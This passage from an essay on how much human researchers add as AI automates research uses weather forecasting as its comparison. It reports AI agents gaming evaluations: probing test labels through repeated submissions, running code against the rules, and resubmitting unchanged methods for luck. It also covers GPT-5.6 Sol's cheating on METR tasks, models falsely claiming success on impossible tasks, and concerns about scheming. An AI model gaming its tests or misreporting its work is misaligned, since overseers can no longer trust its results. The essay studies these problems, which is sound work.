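| AL3, "collaborates", or above | At least large portions of a task, under close human direction | More than 90% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people | None of the work measured |

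The 26% is part of the 90%. In February the share at the "leads" level was below 1%.

This is a large change in how people work, but the index doesn't measure what they add. At AL4 a person supervises, and one supervisor might catch an error that would have ruined a month of experiments while another might approve 200 results without changing any. Both tasks would count as work that Claude "leads". Likewise, if a weather service reported that 80% of its forecasts went out unedited, nobody could tell from that figure whether editing the other 20% improved the forecasts.

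The same problem affects projections of the index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If that happens, people will do much less of the work, but the little they do could still add a lot to the results.

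The index provides weak evidence against the idea that researchers are moving into new jobs. Anthropic sampled 20% of activity each week in July, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. A comparison with January's tasks found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. But six months is a short time, and people could be spending more of their day on checking or planning that they already did.

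Claude's part in the cataloguing is also a reason for caution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

#### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

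OpenAI's figures mostly count activity. In mid-August its agents logged 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight hours of human labor. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* points out that this total adds together agents running at the same time and doesn't mean that each one did as much as a researcher would have. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway. OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind these measures.

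The closest available measure of added value is how often people intervened. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026). This suggests that people were still useful, but it doesn't show how useful they were.

Suppose a person stepped in on 55 of 100 successful tasks. If the agent would have failed all 55 without help, it would have completed only 45 alone, and the person's added value is 122%. If it would have recovered by itself in 45 of those 55, it would have completed 90 alone, and the added value is 11%. OpenAI's figure is consistent with both cases, and it leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because a person misdirected the agent.

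Help Net Security reports that high-level planning remained a rare use of the agents. This is what we would expect if the role-change reading is right. But researchers may do the planning themselves because they are better at it, because they enjoy it, or because nobody has asked the agents to try.

#### How far to trust the companies' figures

Companies that want to show progress reported both sets of figures themselves, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Staff estimates are no more reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speedup isn't the same as the whole company's.

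Even carefully counted output can rise much more than research productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute.

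METR's outside investigation is more credible than either company's own figures, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. The investigation measured how much faster Anthropic's researchers progressed with AI. To find out how much the researchers still add, Anthropic would have to let Claude attempt some of the same projects without them.

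## Research tasks whose results can be scored

A weather service can find out whether its forecasters helped by comparing each forecast with the weather that followed. Some research tasks also have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If researchers are going to follow the same path as forecasters, it should happen on these tasks first.

### What verification does for weather forecasting

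Forecasters can check a forecast of tomorrow's high in Omaha within about a day, and next week's forecast next week. A service that forecasts for hundreds of places several times a day collects a very large number of results in a year, and neither the forecaster nor the model's developers can influence those results.

Developers use the answers to train machine-learning weather models and set post-processing weights, forecasters use them to learn which of their edits helped, and institutions use them to decide whom to trust. After one season of scores, the National Hurricane Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids. Without those scores, the center's specialists and the company could have argued for years about whose forecasts were more accurate.

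Developers can also test a forecasting model on new weather every day. A developer who tries 200 versions of a model on last year's weather and keeps the best one may have picked a version that was just lucky, but can soon find out by scoring its forecasts for the next month.

Even so, verification is imperfect. Rain gauges are far apart, so the rainfall map used to score a forecast is partly an estimate. Meteorologists can also disagree about which score matters, such as whether a wind forecast should have a low average error or get the category right.

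Extreme weather is the hardest to score because there is so little of it. Suppose that a forecaster's errors average 0.2°F less than the guidance's, and that the daily gap between the two errors has a standard deviation of 2°F. After $n$ independent days, the uncertainty in the average gap is $2/\sqrt{n}$. The gain reaches twice its uncertainty when

$$0.2 = 2 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 400$$

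An office gets 400 days of ordinary weather in just over a year. If the forecaster makes the same gain only on the five hottest days of each year, showing it at one station would take 80 years. Pooling many stations helps, but less than the number of stations suggests, because one heat wave covers many of them at once.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

Machine-learning research comes close to these conditions when it aims to raise a measured quantity. A researcher trains a model, scores it on held-out data (data not used in training), and often has the result within hours.

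In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a task of this kind to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic introduced the work in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The task comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the experiment imitates this by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, for instance by picking the better of two replies to a chat message, and gets many of them wrong. The agents have to find a way to train the strong model on these faulty labels so that it performs as well as it would with correct ones.

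The score is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

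Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods as a human baseline, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. In the invented example, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including computing.

The result doesn't show that the agents had better ideas per attempt than people. The people ran far fewer experiments and might have matched the agents if they had run as many. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

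The objection matters less, though, to a lab deciding how to spend its money. At $150 an hour, $18,000 buys 120 hours of a researcher's time, about what the human baseline took. The agents can run many more experiments for the same money, which is a real advantage, just as it is for a weather model to run 50 times overnight. But nobody tested people with software that ran all their experiments, and that would be a harder baseline for the agents to beat.

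People helped the agents succeed by giving each of the nine a different, loosely described research direction. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without assigned directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But in earlier trials, agents that had to follow a detailed workflow set by people did worse than agents that planned their own work.

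#### What failed to transfer

The agents had used the chat data to find their methods, so Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example, combines that with the strong model's prediction to guess the correct label, retrains the model on the guesses and repeats. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but on the production model it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they asked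 for those preferences in the wrong way, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

A 0.97 on one dataset is therefore more like a very good forecast record at one station than like a general improvement in forecasting.

### Ten alignment failures

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving harmful answers when people use tricks to get around safeguards. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

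For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public tests at once. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

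The share of the gap that the agents' best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

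Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. That was a serious handicap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that an idea had made the model worse at mathematics could have tried a milder version the same afternoon, as the agents routinely did.

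The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap and each measured score were typically off by 3 points, the best of them would appear to close about 58%.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on the baseline, as it does with forecasters. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception over several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

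#### Starting the agents from a human idea

Another part of the experiment comes much closer to measuring what people add to AI. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups of runs used the same models and worked on the same failures. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas added roughly nothing.

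This result seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiment, where assigned directions helped a lot. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the conflict could be due to the newer Claude model or to the survey of published methods that Chen and colleagues' agents shared. With the survey, agents in both groups could draw on years of published human work, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods followed one published technique. The result therefore shows only that one more idea from an experienced researcher didn't help agents who had already read the field's papers.

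It also measures only the value of a starting idea. Nobody tested a researcher who stayed with the agents and redirected them when they got stuck. People had already chosen the ten failures, selected the tests and written the rules, so both groups benefited from that work.

A further trial gives some reason to think such methods can work on production models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for scores on the same automated audit that produced these figures, so the released model might have a larger lead on a new test.

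### Mathematical proofs

A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can be checked even more strictly than a weather forecast. The author writes every step in a form that a computer can check, and the computer rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. This check doesn't rely on physical measurements, which can be wrong if an instrument such as a rain gauge is faulty.

Models can also learn from formal proofs, as forecasting models learn from past weather. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system that searched for Lean proofs, added each successful one to its training data and then attempted harder problems. It was far better after eight rounds, and no mathematician had to mark its answers.

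On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had been formalized in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372.

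#### The formally checked results

For the 42%, a reader doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, but does have to check that the computer verified the right statement. An AI system might define a term in an unusual way, or add an assumption that nothing can satisfy. For example, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about a whole number that is both even and odd, because no such number exists. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles, and suggests keeping the theorem's statement in a separate file and checking the finished proof against it.

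A correct proof may also be of little interest. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that a formal check doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. A weather service doesn't have this problem, because people already want to know whether it will rain.

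#### The other results

A human expert has to read the remaining manuscripts, at least until someone formalizes their proofs. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of an earlier set of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. A complete formal proof would have exposed the error before publication.

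Nobody had carefully read most of the 722 manuscripts by the time three were withdrawn, so those figures don't give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well. A weather service's average score measures its accuracy because it includes the bad forecasts along with the good ones. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so outsiders can't tell how often the model produces a convincing proof that is wrong.

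OpenAI could fairly easily estimate what share of its informal proofs contain errors. It could pick 100 at random, try to formalize them all and report how many had errors. The proofs it has formalized so far may be the easiest to check, so their success is weaker evidence that the others are correct.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which its staff helped formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

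### How optimising a score can corrupt it

If the score is badly chosen, a weather model can score well with unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop two inches of rain on one of two neighboring counties, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one county will be perfect half the time and two inches off in both counties otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. A forecast of one inch in each county is always an inch off in both, but its average squared error is only 1. A learned model trained to minimise squared error will therefore tend to spread rain more evenly than it actually falls. This may be one reason German forecasters found their learned model's forecasts smoother than the numerical model's.

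A better scoring rule can reduce the temptation to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25.

A weather model cannot change the weather its forecasts are scored against. An AI agent doing research, however, often works on the same computer systems that run its test, so it may find a way to score well without doing the research.

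This happened repeatedly in the weak-to-strong experiment, where agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some agents worked out the correct labels for the test questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn from the weak teacher. Others trained the model repeatedly from different random starting points, kept whichever version happened to score best and used it to train the next one.

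Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers did their main search on the chat data because it was harder to game, and the successful transfer to other data suggests at least the best method was a real improvement. But with unlimited submissions the test data were no longer truly held out, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

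Chen and colleagues made cheating harder by hiding the test questions and having another AI model check the agents' code. A later search through the agents' work still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the search caught, which was often easy to find because the agents described their plans in their written reasoning. The figure would have been lower if the agents had hidden their plans better.

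#### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a score almost impossible to interpret. METR estimates an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026).

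METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours under this rule, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate rises to more than 270 hours if the cheating attempts count as successes, which is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24.

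Counting every attempt in which a model cheated as a failure probably underestimates its ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them all as successes gives the model credit for writing a program when it only found a loophole. No scoring rule can establish what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

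Repairs like this take human work, and so does building new tests once agents have learned to exploit the old ones. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. Weather forecasters have never had to do much of this work, because they can check each forecast against the weather that follows.

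## Research whose correctness is hard to check

A lot of research produces nothing a computer can score. Research is hard to check when no available test, proof or outcome settles whether it is correct, and everyone has to rely on expert judgment.

It is hard to check whether researchers chose a worthwhile question. A lab that funds one project out of ten never learns what the other nine would have found, so it can't tell whether it picked the best one. The interpretation of an experiment can be just as hard to check. Suppose researchers train an AI model to be more honest, and it then gives fewer false answers in their tests. That result could mean that the model became more honest or that it learned to recognize the tests.

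Safety arguments are even harder to check when they cover untested conditions. If a model behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen test conversations, its rate of bad behavior in conversations of that kind is probably below 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper confidence bound). That result is almost no evidence of how the model will behave when it runs a company's computer network unsupervised. Somebody has to judge whether the two situations are similar enough, and they can't check that judgment the next day, as a forecaster can check a predicted temperature.

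Expert judgment has sometimes been wrong for decades. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, an invisible medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and research that is hard to check may not allow such an experiment.

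### Agents on two unpublished research questions

Academics usually rely on peer review to judge research, but reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and if the conference had repeated its review process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

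Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They gave AI agents the central question of a research paper that wasn't public yet, so the agents couldn't look up its findings. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, to grade the agents' answer as they would a conference submission.

The study used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and extra computing for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

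The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software running the agents. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The graders objected mainly to the evidence. The personas agent tested a few hand-picked traits, and its grader called the experiments and methods "bizarre". The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that none could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both graders also found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered.

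The agents started well, with ideas much like the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had more than 100 hours left.

More criticism probably wouldn't have helped. The agents' own AI reviewer didn't accept any draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

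Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can already recognize good research that it can't yet produce. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. Testing for that ability would require including some good papers.

They also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup had held Claude back. The new agent found a real dataset of the right kind, whereas Claude had mostly used artificial changes to the data. It still made no new contribution. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper.

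#### How much two rejections can show

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. If that had been right for each paper, both would still have been rejected 49% of the time, so two rejections alone are weak evidence. The papers' very low scores are stronger evidence, and the same failures also appeared with a different model.

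The study has no human baseline, because nobody gave human researchers the same questions and only six days to answer them. The original authors had months and far more computing power. But the Claude agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent, and the graders complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number.

The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are among the study's authors. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The researchers published the reviews so that others can dispute them, and plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

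None of the agents worked with a researcher, so the study doesn't measure how much a person would have added. But it suggests that someone who told the agent on the second day to go back and find better data would probably have improved the paper more than someone who corrected its code.

### Errors that reviewers might miss

The graders easily saw that these papers were bad. AI research that looks good to experts but is wrong would be a bigger problem. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect such research in alignment even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage anything.

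A company might use one AI system to help decide whether a more capable successor is safe to release. It would have to combine many experiments into a single estimate of the risk that the successor is scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the estimate is much too low, the company may release a dangerous system and get no chance to correct the mistake, whereas a weather service that makes a bad forecast can do better the next day.

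Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-automated research would be harder to spot. They support these reasons with argument rather than experiments, and some are stronger than others.

Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people miss. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 110 errors and miss 90. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers caught it, 10 obvious and 80 subtle errors remain. In the next round, reviewers catch 25 and miss 65. The number of errors they catch has fallen by 77%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 28%.

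In this example the research did get better, but by much less than the reviewers would think. Training on approval would make it worse only if it also taught the model new ways of looking right when it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that models bluff. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But the testers knew that the tasks were impossible, so these figures don't show that expert reviewers would miss the bluff. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up marketable claims in favor of negative results, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data.

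AI systems may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent testing whether a model schemes might name its file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents cheated in ways their supervisors hadn't predicted. But strange errors become familiar once somebody notices them, and a simple program can then check for the filename problem in every later experiment. The two rejected papers mostly had familiar faults, such as hand-picked data and sweeping conclusions.

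Shared errors worry me more in a large collection of papers than in a single paper, because they can make the collection's evidence look far stronger than it is.

 

Suppose the odds that a new model is safe start out even, and each of ten papers doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1 and the risk falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 and the risk at about 33%. A company that treated the papers as independent could then badly underestimate the risk, even if every paper were correct on its own terms.

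Human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists once did about the aether, but copies of one AI model share all of their training too. Using a second company's model may help less than expected. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of Claude's failures, though this may be partly because the two agents had almost the same instructions.

The volume of AI research makes checking harder. If a careful review takes two days, one person can check about 120 papers in a working year, and OpenAI released six times that many mathematical manuscripts in a day. Checking a random sample would give a lab a fair estimate of the error rate, as long as reviewers can recognize the errors. But the sample could easily miss the one flawed paper that a safety argument depends on. Bowkis and colleagues point out that asking an AI agent to select the key papers means trusting its judgment about which ones matter.

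Their most speculative reason is that safety arguments for a superintelligent system might use concepts that people can't follow. People can sometimes check an argument without following it, since a computer can verify a Lean proof that no mathematician has read. That doesn't yet work for these safety arguments, because nobody has turned the claim that a system will behave well in the real world into a theorem.

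#### Proposed remedies

People can't simply reward correct answers if they don't know which answers are correct. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways around this and think both have unsolved problems.

One approach is to train a model on a similar task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, researchers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design better ones. But to know whether the skill had carried over, they would need to be able to judge its designs.

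Scalable oversight uses AI to help people check AI's work. Two AI systems might debate a claim in front of a human judge, or a system might break a hard question into easier parts. Some of the parts will still need difficult judgments, though, and someone has to combine the answers without counting shared evidence twice. Existing methods don't deal with that well.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Another agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies, which would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. This would leave people with less to check, but the new studies could get a perfect score by repeating the original papers' mistakes.

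### Carlsmith's case for trying anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries about many of the same problems and still thinks people should try extremely hard to automate this work. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety research depends on a few slow humans, safety will fall behind. He doesn't think it wise to rely instead on the problem being easy, on having plenty of time, on a long worldwide pause in AI development, or on someone learning to emulate human brains on computers.

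His target is also lower than "solve alignment with AI" might suggest, since the AI would only have to match the best human experts at alignment research. It could then help with the harder problem of superintelligence. At least in the first step, people would be checking work at about the level of their own best researchers.

To explain how people could check such research, Carlsmith first divides research into three kinds. The first aims to improve a number. The second is normal science, where success is less clear-cut but experiments and mathematics limit how long a bad idea can last. The third is conceptual research, including philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is normal science, so he would automate that part early and use it to develop better ways of checking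 the conceptual part.

People can examine the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. A detective might believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing so much detail. With AI, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to predict how well it will do on problems they can't mark. These predictions are unreliable if the model deliberately behaves well only when people can check, so Carlsmith strongly emphasizes detecting scheming.

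#### Replies to Carlsmith

An earlier post, *Automation collapse*, disputes the idea that people can rely mostly on experiments. Suppose an AI system invents a safety method and people check it only by running tests. They still need a reason to believe that the tests would expose a dangerous system. They can write that argument themselves, as they would for a method of their own, or let the AI write it and then check the AI's reasoning, which they had hoped to avoid. The post accepts that automation could still make the work much faster.

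Carlsmith concedes that combining experiments into a safety argument is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do enough of it to build the first expert-level AI researcher, but he expects that getting all the way to safe superintelligence will take much more. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he still thinks alignment may require a lot of conceptual research.

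*Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic, arguing that if models have poor research taste, researchers could let them try lots of things, keep the most interesting findings and have the models replicate those many times. Replication is good at exposing flukes, but it can't expose a wrong interpretation. If a model has learned to recognize honesty tests, for example, repeating a test will give the same misleading answer each time.

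The two rejected papers were normal science, and experts could judge them with confidence, as Carlsmith would expect. But his plan depends on AI doing normal science at the level of top researchers, and these agents were far below that level.

### What happens to human judgment without a score

The lack of a score supports two opposite predictions about researchers. The first is that their judgment will stay valuable because nothing else can check the AI's work. A weather service can hand the routine forecast to a model once scores show that the model is better. If no score can show that an AI system has better research judgment than people, a lab has much weaker grounds to hand over its decisions.

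This prediction assumes that people can check the research. They may do it poorly even if no other check is available, and the disagreement between the NeurIPS committees is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

The other prediction is that human judgment will become less valuable without anyone noticing. In 2012 the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters were doing worse than a corrected ensemble on temperatures five to seven days ahead, and it took a careful comparison to show this. Without temperature measurements to check against, they could have kept editing forecasts for years in the belief that they were improving them, and their experience would have seemed a good reason to let them continue.

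But a missing score doesn't make anyone's judgment less valuable. That happens only if the AI's judgment improves or people's gets worse, perhaps because they no longer run the experiments that taught them what to look for. A company that can't measure what its human reviewers contribute might also make the opposite mistake, cutting them to save money and learning only much later that they had been catching important errors.

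Researchers could keep their jobs and feel confident that they were needed under either prediction, so we can't tell from staff numbers or surveys which prediction is right. Somebody has to find a way to score at least some of the judgments.

#### Planted errors

One way to test reviewers is to hide known errors in research papers and see who finds them. Carlsmith suggests trying this with subtly bad philosophical arguments. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to catch them. Measuring what people add would also require having AI reviewers look for the errors alone.

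Suppose a test has 100 planted errors. The AI reviewers find 70, and a person working with them raises the total to 82, which cuts missed errors by 40%, from 30 to 18. A year later, better AI reviewers find 90, and the person raises the total to 91. Although the person may be just as careful as before, they now cut missed errors by only 10%. The test also needs papers without planted errors, to penalize reviewers who object to everything.

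Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. People tend to plant errors that other people would think of, which gives human reviewers an advantage. Having an AI agent plant the errors partly solves this problem. Researchers could also use published papers whose errors were discovered later, provided that the AI reviewers haven't read about those errors.

#### Questions answered later

Some judgments that nobody can check today will be easy to check in a year or two. Researchers and AI systems could each write down the probability that a finding will replicate, or that a safety method will still work on the next generation of models. Once the results are known, Brier scores would show whose probabilities were more accurate, and whether combining the two was more accurate than either.

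Researchers could avoid the wait by testing an AI system on recent results it hasn't seen. Carlsmith suggests withholding new work in string theory from a model's training data, then testing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce it. Kirgis and colleagues could adapt their design by giving a second agent an hour of a researcher's advice each day, then asking graders to compare the two agents' papers without knowing which was which. This would directly measure whether human judgment improved the work in the graders' opinion.

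Questions that eventually get answered aren't a fair sample of hard-to-check research, which also includes questions that never do. Comparing questions that took different lengths of time to settle would help. If people's lead over AI is larger on questions that took two years than on questions that took two months, their judgment may well be even more useful on questions that are never settled. If the lead disappears on the slower questions, there is little reason to expect it to return on questions nobody can settle.

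## The atmosphere's fixed laws and the changing questions of research

Scoring people and AI on research questions that take two years to settle helps only if the result still applies two years later. In weather forecasting it usually does, because the target is stable in three ways.

The laws that govern the atmosphere don't change. A developer who in 1990 found a better way to represent clouds could expect it to still help in 2020, so improvements added up over decades. Old observations also stay useful, and a machine-learning weather model can use data from a 1985 storm to help predict one next week.

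The question also stays the same, so forecasters can compare scores across decades. The National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of its individual Atlantic forecasts from 1970 to 2025, matched with forecasts from simple statistical models for the same storms. If both sets of errors shrink, the storms may just have been easier to predict, but if only the official errors shrink, the forecasts have improved.

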